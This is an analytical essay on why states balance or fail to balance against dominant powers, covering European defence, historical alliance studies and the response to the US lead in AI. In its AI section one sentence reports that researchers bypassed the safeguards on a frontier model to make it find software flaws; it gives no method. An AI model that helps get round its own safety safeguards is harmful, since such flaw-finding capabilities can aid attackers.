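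Trump probably helped to sustain the increase in defence spending. In March 2025, weeks after he berated the Ukrainian president in the White House, Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limits. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, had said on election night that Europe must achieve independence from the United States. Without the shock Trump caused, spending growth might have slowed a year earlier.

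### Could Europe do without the United States?

The year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Hugo Meijer and Stephen Brooks (2021) asked in *Illusions of Autonomy* what would happen if the United States left Europe completely. They were answering American advocates of restraint who wanted it to leave. Walt had called the idea that the EU lacked the means to defend itself against Russia "risible", and Posen thought that any two of Germany, France and Britain could easily balance Russia. Meijer and Brooks chose a complete withdrawal because it would give Europeans the strongest push towards a common defence. If that would not be enough, a partial withdrawal would not be either.

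They found two obstacles that make each other worse: a shortage of forces and what they called "strategic cacophony", or deep disagreement about threats. In a talk on the article, Meijer (2022) explained that they had compared 29 countries by coding the judgements of 18 experts, checking them against official documents, and interviewing senior officials where the answer was unclear. Ireland and much of southern and south-eastern Europe regarded Russia as unimportant or no threat. France saw a threat but worried more about Africa and the Mediterranean. Germany and Britain gave Russia about the same weight as dangers such as terrorism. Some central and northern states put Russia first but had other serious worries. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states ranked Russia far ahead of everything else.

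European countries were also short of forces. Between 1990 and 2020 they cut their battle tanks by 85 percent, their artillery by 56 percent and their active troops by almost 60 percent. Much of what remained did not work. In 2018 fewer than 40 percent of Germany's Leopard 2 tanks were available for use. Europeans also lacked the satellites, surveillance aircraft and trained specialists needed to find targets and share information, and had depended on the Americans for these even against Libya in 2011.

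Meijer and Brooks expected an American departure to move Germany and Britain towards ranking Russia as their main threat. They expected that France would not change its ranking and might even side with Russia. They added that if every country moved Russia up one step in its ranking of threats, the countries would still disagree. But countries can form a coalition without ranking threats identically, as long as enough of them fear one threat enough to pay for a defence against it. If every country made that shift, none would regard Russia as unimportant, and Germany and Britain would rank it first.

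Something like this has happened since 2022, though the cause was Russia's invasion of Ukraine and not an American withdrawal. France also moved, contrary to their expectation, and in March 2025 Macron told the French that Russia had become a threat to their country and to Europe. But Fiott (2026) finds that the war brought threat perceptions closer without producing a common strategic outlook. Kurşun and Devrim (2026), in *European Security at a Crossroads*, still see three groups of countries: an east focused on Russia, a south preoccupied with migration and instability, and larger powers with many concerns.

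Posen (2025) makes the opposing case in *European Military Autonomy*, arguing that Europeans could meet an earlier NATO goal without much American help. The goal was to be able to move ten brigades (army units of a few thousand soldiers each) and 30 fighter squadrons to eastern Europe within 30 days. The ten brigades would come from France, Germany and Britain and would join the Polish army as a reserve.

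| Countries | Combat brigades | Available at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France, Germany and Britain | 21 | 10 |
| Poland | 14 | 14 |
| Finland | 12 | 12 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 9 | 9 |
| Other northern and western allies, including Canada | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 72 | 56 |

Posen estimates that after the war in Ukraine, Russia might rebuild an army of 70 to 80 regiments and 40 independent brigades, or 110 to 120 units in total. He counts a Western brigade as worth at least one and a half of these units, so 72 Western brigades would equal about 108 of them. Russia would also have to keep some of its forces near Ukraine, Finland and China. The multiplier is Posen's own judgement, and if a Western brigade were worth no more than a Russian unit, Russia would have a large advantage on paper.

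The table weakens the argument that European states disagree too much about threats to defend themselves together. Of the 56 brigades available at once, 35 belong to the five countries that already feared Russia most in 2021. Posen's plan needs three more governments to agree, not all 29. Russia has also lost thousands of tanks in Ukraine since Meijer and Brooks counted its equipment.

The plan is weakest in the Baltic states, which have about 750 kilometres of border with Russia and Belarus. Holding that border as densely as Ukraine holds its front would take nearly 30 brigades, and the Baltic states have nine. Posen would keep the reserve in Poland, where it could threaten Belarus or Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic coast, if Russia attacked. France, Germany and Britain would then have to agree, perhaps within days, to attack Russian soil. Posen notes that Britain and France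 have about 500 warheads but doesn't discuss how the three governments would respond to Russian nuclear threats. Disagreements among governments could matter a great deal then, even if they matter little while those governments are buying brigades.

### How a common defence stalls

European governments spent far more on defence in 2025 than Russia did. The European Defence Agency puts EU spending at €418 billion and Russian spending at about €132 billion, or €282 billion after adjusting for lower prices in Russia. Turning this money into a defence that works without the United States takes several further steps, and governments can get stuck at each of them.

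Brookings' *How must Europe reorganize its conventional defense* lists aerial refuelling among the services for which Europe still depends on the United States. To acquire enough tanker aircraft of their own, the EU's governments would first have to agree to put tankers ahead of other equipment. Poland might prefer air defence for its cities, and Portugal might prefer ships to patrol the Atlantic.

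They would then need the authority to act together. EU decisions on defence generally require every government's consent, so any one can block the rest. For years Hungary held up some €6.6 billion meant to repay governments for arms they had given Ukraine. The treaties also bar the EU from paying for military operations out of its ordinary budget. Governments work around these limits when they can, as in May 2025, when they created €150 billion in joint loans for arms under an emergency clause that allows a majority vote. But each country has to repay what it borrows, which deters those with large debts. The agency reports that only a limited number of members have made full use of the loans and of looser deficit rules, so the plan may raise less than the €800 billion the EU advertised.

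Another obstacle is that governments prefer to buy arms from their own manufacturers. EU law lets them exempt arms contracts from open competition to protect their essential security, and ministers like to keep the jobs at home. Meijer estimated that Europeans bought about 80 percent of their equipment domestically over three decades, and counted sixteen major military shipyards in the EU against two in the United States. In 2025 joint European purchases were about 11 percent of the total, against a target of 35 percent, though only 19 of the 27 members reported figures. When ministries buy alone, each orders a few aircraft to its own specification, which raises the price per aircraft. An American model already in production then looks cheaper and arrives sooner.

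Finally, the force would need a commander. NATO's top commander is an American, and Meijer doubted that France would accept permanent German command, or that Britain would accept permanent command by either country. An essay published by the IMF (2026) calls for a separate European command structure and describes how willing countries could bypass the EU rules that keep defence national.

Each of these obstacles is easier for a small group of states to overcome. Eight countries share a fleet of Airbus tankers based at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, with about a dozen aircraft delivered or on order. *Making defence European again*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes building on this by reorganising NATO's command into regional coalitions whose members see similar threats.

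American policy also contributed to these difficulties. Wertheim argues that successive American governments suppressed European attempts at independent defence after the Cold War because leading Europe seemed to involve little burden or risk. The United States therefore complained for decades that its allies did too little, while discouraging the kind of effort that would have made them less dependent.

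### Tariffs, Greenland and the 5 percent pledge

The Trump administration has asked Europeans for money and trade concessions, and has asked Denmark for territory. NATO's members promised at a summit in The Hague in June 2025 to spend 5 percent of national income by 2035. According to NATO, this means at least 3.5 percent on core defence and up to 1.5 percent on related items such as infrastructure. Spain signed but said that about 2.1 percent would be enough for it.

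A month later the EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports and shelved the retaliation it had prepared against €93 billion of American goods. It also promised to abolish its own tariffs on American industrial goods, and spoke of buying $750 billion of American energy. The EU's economy is not much smaller than America's, and trade is where its members act as one, so weakness cannot fully explain the concession. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended the deal partly by saying that it concerned security and Ukraine as well as trade.

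In March 2025 the United States stopped sending Ukraine arms and intelligence for about a week, and Europeans had no substitute for either. Brussels Signal's *Europe still has the power of what exactly* (2025) recounts that in July Trump agreed to send Patriot air defence missiles and other weapons if European countries paid for them. Giving way on tariffs was humiliating for Europe, but a trade war might have deprived Ukraine of weapons that only the Americans could supply.

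European governments responded differently over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark that Trump had wanted since his first term. In January 2026 Denmark and several allies sent small numbers of troops there. On 17 January Trump announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries until they agreed to the island's sale. European governments refused, the EU prepared to revive its €93 billion retaliation package, and the European Parliament stopped work on the trade deal. Four days later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, Trump withdrew the tariffs and spoke of a framework for an agreement. Falling markets and objections in Congress may have influenced him as much as European firmness. The Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025) still listed Greenland among the alliance's disputes in an April 2026 update, alongside the American war with Iran.

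European opinion of the United States had already worsened. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Poles with a favourable view of the United States fell from 86 to 55 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the share of Germans from 49 to 33 percent. Not all voters concluded that they should pay for their own defence. In a 2025 poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations, 70 percent of people in Poland and Denmark supported higher military spending, but only 17 percent in Italy did.

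### Paying, hedging or balancing

The figures for 2025 help distinguish countries that were arming out of fear from those arming to satisfy the United States. According to DW, Poland, the Baltic states, Denmark and Norway each spent a larger share of national income than the United States did. Ten other allies, including France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Canada, reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 percent. A government arming out of fear has no reason to stop almost exactly at the 2 percent target. Slovenia was one of the ten, and in June 2026 its new government told the European Defence Agency that the true figure for 2025 was 1.57 percent.

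For these countries, much of the increase looks like an effort to keep American protection. The states near Russia are spending more to balance against Russia, which would make sense whoever was US president. Greece belongs to neither group. It is one of the five allies expected to meet the full 5 percent in 2026, along with Poland and the Baltic states, but it has long armed mainly against Turkey, a fellow NATO member.

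Arms purchases also point towards payment. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the United States supplied 64 percent of the major arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–24, up from 52 percent in the previous five years. Most of those orders predate Trump's return, so they show Europe's earlier dependence more than its response to him. Macron has urged Europeans to buy the French Rafale fighter instead of the American F-35, and the Franco-Italian SAMP/T air defence system instead of Patriot. Rough and Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argue that European industry cannot supply what autonomy would require and that Europe should tighten its industrial ties with the United States.

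In September 2025 Denmark chose the Franco-Italian SAMP/T air defence system over the American Patriot. In October it ordered sixteen more American F-35s, while Trump was still claiming Greenland. Denmark may have bought the F-35s simply because it already flew them, but a state that buys arms from its protector while developing an alternative is hedging by almost any definition. Europe has taken similar steps more widely. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and the EU has pursued new trade agreements with Indonesia, India and the South American bloc Mercosur. Momtaz (2025), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that such steps are too timid and that Europe is wasting a chance to lead countries that distrust both Washington and Beijing.

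European states show little sign of balancing against the United States. They defended one territory, Greenland, and stopped when the threat receded. They have not tried to reduce American power or close American bases. In January 2026 Rutte told the European Parliament that anyone who thought Europe could defend itself without the United States was "dreaming", according to Beyond the Horizon. War on the Rocks reports that European policymakers in Munich the following month gave a standing ovation to the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, though his speech had offered little evidence of a change in American attitudes.

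Europe's hedge is thin in the longer-term capabilities that autonomy needs most. The European Defence Agency judges that its members are filling urgent gaps in equipment at the expense of these capabilities. Between 2023 and 2025 their spending on equipment and research rose by 75 percent, but the number of personnel rose by only 3.8 percent. Cost is probably not the main reason for the weakness. The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated in 2025 that replacing the American conventional forces assigned to Europe would cost about $1 trillion over 25 years. That averages $40 billion a year, about 6 percent of what Europe and Canada plan to spend on defence in 2026.

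Brookings expects some of the military capabilities Europe lacks to be ready in a couple of years and others to take a decade or longer. Until then, a European government that is quietly preparing for an American withdrawal has good reason to keep flattering Washington. To outsiders, it will look much like a government that flatters Washington without making any such preparations.

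## Testing the explanations against each other

Cautious European governments are hard to tell from merely compliant ones, and the same difficulty applies to the whole record. Germany in the mid-1990s had the world's third-largest economy, shrank its armed forces and did nothing to counter American power. Its leaders may have regarded the United States as a friend, or as too strong to oppose. They may have expected other states to provide any counterweight, or absorbing East Germany may have left them little money or attention to spare. All four explanations fit, and adding more states that did nothing would not help a researcher choose between them. A researcher can separate them only by observing what a state does when its circumstances change.

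| Why the state does not balance | The leader becomes more threatening | Its lead shrinks | More states could join a coalition | A new government takes office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The leader seems harmless | Balancing begins, mostly among the states it threatens | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless the new government judges the danger differently |
| The leader is too strong | Compliance | Balancing begins | Balancing becomes likelier | Little change |
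| Each state waits for the others | The state with most at stake does more and the rest still wait | One strong rival may act alone and the rest still wait | Each state does no more than before, and perhaps less | Little change |
| Politics at home gets in the way | A late or weak response | Little change | Little change | The response changes |

The table has no separate row for Kuik's hedging states because their response to a more threatening leader would depend on whether they could find a reliable protector.

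The column on allies separates two explanations that are otherwise easy to confuse. Suppose a fifth state that values security at 3 joins the earlier worked example, in which four states value it at 4, 3, 2 and 1. The largest state still supplies 4 units and the newcomer supplies nothing, so the extra ally adds no security. But if contributions achieve nothing until they total 25 units, adding the newcomer cuts each existing state's proportional share by almost a quarter. More potential allies should therefore help states that face a leader too strong for the existing coalition, and do little for states that are waiting for one another.

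The explanations are hard to test against each other because the causes they propose seldom change one at a time. A dominant power that has become more threatening has often become stronger too, and voters may choose a new government because the danger has grown. The large historical studies deal with this by comparing many cases.

### Armies and navies since 1495

In a 2005 study, the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson examined when Europe's great powers allied against the strongest land power between 1495 and 1999. They found no general habit of balancing against the strongest state, but coalitions became common once it held about a third of the great powers' military capabilities. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) restated that the great powers systematically opposed land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but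 not leading states that were weaker.

The pattern at sea is the reverse. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, counted alliances for and against the leading sea power over the same five centuries. Coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller when it held more naval power, and great powers allied with it more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson argue that a large army can cross a border, seize territory and replace a government, while a navy mostly protects trade. The Netherlands in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth wanted markets more than they wanted other great powers' land. In 1915 the British writer Norman Angell explained why the world feared German militarism more than British sea power: "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does." Other states also had reasons to join the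 sea power. It could support them against a dangerous neighbour, admit them to the trading system it led, or share the spoils of a war it was likely to win. Levy and Thompson conclude that the absence of a coalition against the United States is not puzzling.

These results count against the idea that strength alone deters resistance, since stronger land powers met more resistance. But no European land power had a lead as large as the American one after 1991, so the study cannot test Wohlforth's claim that balancing stops once a lead passes a certain threshold. The result at sea fits three explanations in the table. A strong naval leader may seem harmless, be too strong to oppose, or provide security that others enjoy for free.

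The sea powers are also few, and the greatest of them, Britain and the United States, had water between themselves and the other great powers, so it is hard to tell whether other states tolerated them because of their reliance on navies or because of their distance. Sea powers have sometimes faced coalitions too. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic fought Britain between 1778 and 1783, when it had the strongest navy in the world. In a 2024 thesis on early modern Europe, Janzekovic argues that historians have neglected the balance of power at sea, although people at the time measured one another's fleets and states reacted when those fleets grew. Counting alliances also misses internal balancing, such as the battle fleet that Germany began to build against Britain in 1898.

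The United States does not perfectly match earlier sea powers either. It has kept tens of thousands of troops in Europe and Asia since 1945, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq and replaced the government there, which is what Levy and Thompson say armies do. But most of those troops are in countries that want them, and the United States has not tried to conquer another great power.

### Dangerous neighbours that nobody stopped

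The European record may be unusual. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) collects eight case studies of systems that balance-of-power theorists had rarely considered. The cases range from the Assyrian Empire (900–600 BCE) to East Asia (1300–1900), and include ancient Greece, India, China and Rome, and the Americas (1400–1800).

They classed a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. A king who joined a would-be dominant power against a local enemy counted as bandwagoning. Where one state did become dominant, they applied a more lenient test, looking for signs that others had at least tried to prevent it by allying, arming or copying the leader's methods.

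One state repeatedly came to dominate the others. These dominant states were threatening, so a lack of fear cannot explain why the others failed to counterbalance them. China's Warring States period shows how a coalition can fail against an obvious danger. From about 266 BCE, the state of Qin followed its minister Fan Ju's advice to befriend distant states and attack nearby ones. Qi, the most distant state, stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the others, then surrendered in 221 BCE, ending the period.

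Old local quarrels had a similar effect in Greece. When Persia invaded in 480 BCE, Thebes fought on the Persian side and Argos stayed neutral, largely out of hatred for Sparta, which led the resistance. The coalition of about thirty cities won without them.

States could also misjudge which power was the greater danger. Around 201 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome helped, and by 146 BCE it controlled Greece. Kaufman and colleagues point out that this is a general problem when several states might become dominant, because a move against one may help another.

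The ancient cases support collective action problems and sheer strength more than the other explanations. They are less informative about domestic division, partly because little evidence survives of what rulers and their opponents argued about. Applying them to the present is also risky. An ancient conqueror could gain farmland, soldiers and taxes from each victory and grow stronger as it advanced, which is much harder when the conquered territory has an industrial economy and a nationalist population.

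If domination is so common, modern Europe's escape from it needs explaining. Part of the reason is that new powers, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering from the edges of the system just when a state at the centre was about to win. Daniel Nexon, an American political scientist who reviewed this book alongside three others, wrote in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that strong versions of the theory are not compatible with the combined evidence. He thought a weak version might be, but only if it gave up Waltz's claim that balancing produces balanced systems.

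### Obstruction without arms

After 1991, scholars disagreed about whether states were failing to balance. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers had already begun to balance by using institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American policy. He warned that soft balancing could turn into military balancing if the Bush administration kept up its aggressive unilateral policies. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, made a similar argument about "second-tier" major powers, including Britain, Japan, India, China and Russia. He accepted that none of them feared for its existence as a state, which is why they had not armed.

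The dispute affects the choice between the first two rows of the table. If France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq because they feared American power, then they considered the United States a threat and held back from arming because it was too strong. If they only thought the invasion was a bad idea, their opposition is not evidence of how they saw American power.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, counted a policy as soft balancing only if a state adopted it in response to American power itself and expected it to reduce America's ability to threaten that state. A government might also obstruct the United States because it wants money, has a security problem in its own region, disagrees with a policy, or has voters who like to see it stand up to Washington. In 2002, for example, Gerhard Schröder's opposition to an Iraq war helped him win a close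 German election.

Leaders may talk about a "multipolar world" for any of these reasons, so Brooks and Wohlforth looked instead at whether a policy made a real difference to American power and whether the government would give up anything it valued to pursue it. They applied this test to Russia's partnerships with China and India, the strongest case for soft balancing because Russia was selling both countries weapons that could shift the military balance. They found that Russia made these sales mainly to save its collapsing arms industry. It sold India more advanced weapons than it sold China, partly as insurance against China. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body that includes Russia and China and excludes the United States, dealt mostly with borders and Islamist militants. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it became the first international organisation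 to condemn them formally, and Russia and China then supported the American campaign in Afghanistan.

They also recalled how much obstruction the United States had tolerated from its allies. In the 1960s France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the US Treasury to undermine the dollar's role, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. Nobody mistook these governments for rivals, because everyone could compare them with the Soviet Union.

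Brooks and Wohlforth had the stronger argument in 2005, though some of their evidence is out of date. They described trade between Russia and China as feeble, but it passed $200 billion in 2023. Their test still works. China was willing to help Russia, but less so when helping put its own banks at risk. In 2024, when the United States threatened to punish banks that financed Russia's war industry, several large Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russian customers.

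Layne adds a category that is harder to dismiss, "economic prebalancing", in which a state avoids an early arms race and first tries to close the economic and technological gap with the leader. China's conduct from the 1990s fits this description, and China later built up its forces. But every poor country wants to become richer, so observers could not have known that China's growth was meant for balancing until the arms build-up.

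A third explanation is that there was little to balance against. Lieber and Alexander (2005) argue in *Waiting for Balancing* that American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, and that most other countries either shared its aims or had no stake in the fight. They expected balancing only from states that the United States was targeting, but those states responded differently to much the same threat. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and Iran kept enriching uranium, while Libya gave up its weapons programmes nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Threat alone therefore did not determine what a targeted state would do.

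### A new government facing the same power

The Philippine reversal after 2022 shows how far a new president can change a country's policy toward a neighbour whose claims have not changed. South Korea provides a second comparison, less complicated by confrontation. In October 2017 Moon Jae-in's left-leaning government told China that it had no plans to add American missile defence batteries, join an American missile defence network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. In August 2023 his conservative successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, agreed at Camp David with the American and Japanese leaders to hold yearly joint exercises and to consult one another in a crisis.

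South Korea's tone toward China changed greatly between Moon and Yoon, though China had done little in that time to cause it. Yet the alliance with the United States continued under both presidents, and the defence budget grew faster under Moon, averaging more than 6 percent a year, than under Yoon. Much of that money was meant to deter North Korea, so it is weak evidence of how South Korea responded to China. Still, the Philippine pattern was much the same.

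The evidence supports domestic explanations, but only for part of what states do. A new government readily changes whom it visits, what it signs and which incidents it publicises, but finds it harder to replace an army's equipment or an ally.

### The same governments facing a harsher leader

Emmanuel Macron of France, Mette Frederiksen of Denmark and Giorgia Meloni of Italy had all been in office for years when American policy turned against Europe in 2025. If they had held back from balancing against the United States only because it seemed harmless, its tariffs and its claim to Greenland should have prompted some balancing. European governments instead responded mostly with insurance and compliance.

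Canada had even more reason to be alarmed, because Trump spoke repeatedly of making it the 51st state. The governing Liberal Party stayed in power under a new prime minister, Mark Carney. Canada raised its defence spending, agreed to join the EU's joint arms loans and, in January 2026, made a trade deal with China. But it stayed in the air defence command it runs jointly with the United States.

This comparison suggests that the dominant power's strength explains the lack of counterbalancing better than its harmlessness does. But defenders of the threat explanation can fairly reply that few Europeans or Canadians expected an American invasion, and that European resistance was firmest over Greenland, where the threat to territory was most concrete.

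A second danger probably matters as much. Frendem (2016) argues in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* that most realist theories wrongly assume a state faces only one important threat. In his theory, a state also fears its neighbours. Opposing a potential hegemon uses up forces the state may need against them and gives them a chance to ally with the hegemon. Frendem expects a state to side with the potential hegemon when balancing would expose it to a dangerous neighbour and siding with the hegemon is unlikely to encourage a bid for domination. Europeans who need American help against Russia are in something like that position. Canada has no such neighbour apart from the United States itself, so its dependence on American trade and the difference in size explain its behaviour better.

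### One leader, near and far

Distance helps a state feel safe, so a dominant power's neighbours should resist it most. This is roughly true of Russia, since the countries closest to it spend the most on defence, but not of the United States. Mexico had lost about half its territory to the United States by 1848, and American troops occupied the port of Veracruz in 1914 and crossed the northern border in 1916. In 1917 Germany offered Mexico an alliance and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. President Venustiano Carranza had officers study the proposal, and they advised against it. Germany could not get weapons across an ocean that the British navy controlled, and Mexico was still emerging from a civil war.

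Cuba was even closer to American forces, but it did balance against the United States. After the revolution of 1959 it turned to the Soviet Union, which could deliver what Germany could not, and in 1962 it accepted Soviet nuclear missiles. The revolution gave Cuba a government that wanted a different patron, and the Soviet offer made one available. Both conditions seem to have been necessary, because many Latin American governments resented the United States but found no one to defend them.

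Kaufman and colleagues list two conditions that realists have added to the theory, which help explain the difference between the Americas and Europe. Neighbours have more reason to balance than distant states, but the weakest and most exposed states will hide or join the leader, and medium-strength states will hedge. Poland can add a great deal to a defence against Russia, especially with allies behind it, while Mexico alone could add almost nothing to a defence against the United States. Being near a strong state makes resistance more urgent but also makes punishment easier. Which effect is greater depends on the threatened state's own strength and whether an outside protector is available.

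### What is left for domestic politics

Domestic politics explains less than Schweller's cases suggest, at least for great powers, once threat, distance and strength are taken into account. Frendem tested his theory on European great powers between 1683 and 1913 and found that their relative strength and location predicted their choice of allies better than rival approaches. The period includes the French Revolution, the revolutions of 1848 and many changes of ruler, any of which might have upset the pattern. However, he designed both the theory and the tests, and domestic quarrels matter less to alliances than to any other part of foreign policy.

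Domestic politics does better at explaining the delay and quality of a response. A country may arm two years later than another with the same reason and means to do so, or buy the wrong weapons, as Taiwan's budget dispute shows. Domestic politics also explains much about weak states with insecure rulers. In Uzbekistan in 2005, a change in who could keep the president in power was enough to change the alliance. But most of these states are too weak to affect whether a dominant power has a counterweight.

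The evidence cannot settle why other great powers did not counterbalance the United States after 1991. The United States was friendly to most of them, far from most of them, much stronger than any of them and their largest export market. Because these conditions occurred together, even knowing exactly what each government was thinking would not show what it would have done if one condition had been absent.

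China's rise changes several of these conditions. It borders fourteen countries, has both a large army and the world's largest navy by number of ships, and is much closer to its likely opponents than the United States has ever been. If armies provoke coalitions and navies do not, China should meet more resistance than the United States did at a similar level of strength. Japan, India and Australia are arming and cooperating more closely, as this argument predicts, while most of Southeast Asia is not. But China's neighbours can also turn to the United States for protection, and no state could offer that against the United States after 1991. Stronger resistance to China could therefore be due to its army, its nearness or its neighbours' access to a strong ally.

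## How states have responded to the American lead in AI

After 1991, governments that wanted some distance from the United States had no comparably powerful state to turn to. The United States also has a large lead in artificial intelligence (AI), but China offers models that are only months behind, many of them free. Most governments have stayed close to the United States, though some have also used Chinese technology or started to build their own.

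### The size of the lead

The American lead in AI is widest in investment. Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), puts private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding, so the real gap is narrower. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. That is more than America's European allies and Canada together plan to spend on defence that year.

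The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. A team at Oxford University counted the sites where cloud companies rent out computing power for AI. American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, and only about 32 countries had any. The count doesn't account for the size of each site, so it probably understates the American lead.

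The American lead is much shorter in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) puts the lag of openly released models behind proprietary ones at five to twelve months. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make the model work and anyone can run a copy. A seven-month lag may matter little to a hospital or a tax office, but it may matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model.

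Other countries are far behind the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the twenty, which include the EU, is home to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall below it. The threshold measures computation, not ability, but the gap in model counts is similar. South Korea's science ministry reports that the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea 8.

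### Eighteen days in June 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave it to twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their systems. Foreign governments depended on the company's invitation for access. Britain's AI Security Institute received it, and Anthropic offered it to the EU after talks. By June, 200 institutions in 15 countries had the model, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

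On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026), the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific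 AI models.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allies a product without denying foreign attackers anything they could not get from a Chinese model.

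The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, reports that officials in Brussels had long feared an American "kill switch". Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, called the episode further proof that the EU needed technological sovereignty, and told Euronews, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, describes similar alarm among Canadian leaders.

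In the meetings, European leaders mostly asked for access. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told a working lunch on 17 June that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides. German chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington. Emmanuel Macron discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive and, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), explored giving the models to "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies. Europe makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, but the leaders did not publicly threaten to withhold them.

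More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts also signed an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The government meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, alert officials to malicious use and give American agencies early access to its most advanced models. The published terms did not promise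 other countries access or warning before another cut-off. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with Washington.

The allies' requests look more like the compliance expected of states that find the leader too strong to oppose than the balancing expected of states that had only thought it harmless. But this is weak evidence, because the cut-off lasted eighteen days, affected Americans too, and came from a worry about hacking rather than a quarrel with any ally. No government could have built an alternative in that time.

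The episode also showed that a data centre's location matters less than who controls the models in it. Customers who reached Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too, wherever the servers were. Other kinds of dependence are slower to exploit. A country that has bought American chips keeps them, though it may need an American export licence for the next order. And nobody can take back an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded.

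### The EU joins Pax Silica

On 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission published its strategy for technological sovereignty, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026). The same day, the member states' ambassadors approved the EU's entry into Pax Silica without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The United States had launched this group in December 2025 to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips, computing power and AI models, and to coordinate export controls against China.

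France had objected to the EU joining Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, which it saw as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. It denied being the only government to delay the Commission's mandate to join. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join and show Washington a united front. The declaration is not legally binding, which could reassure the doubters. Paulic, in *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join*, quotes an assurance that it leaves the EU's regulatory autonomy intact.

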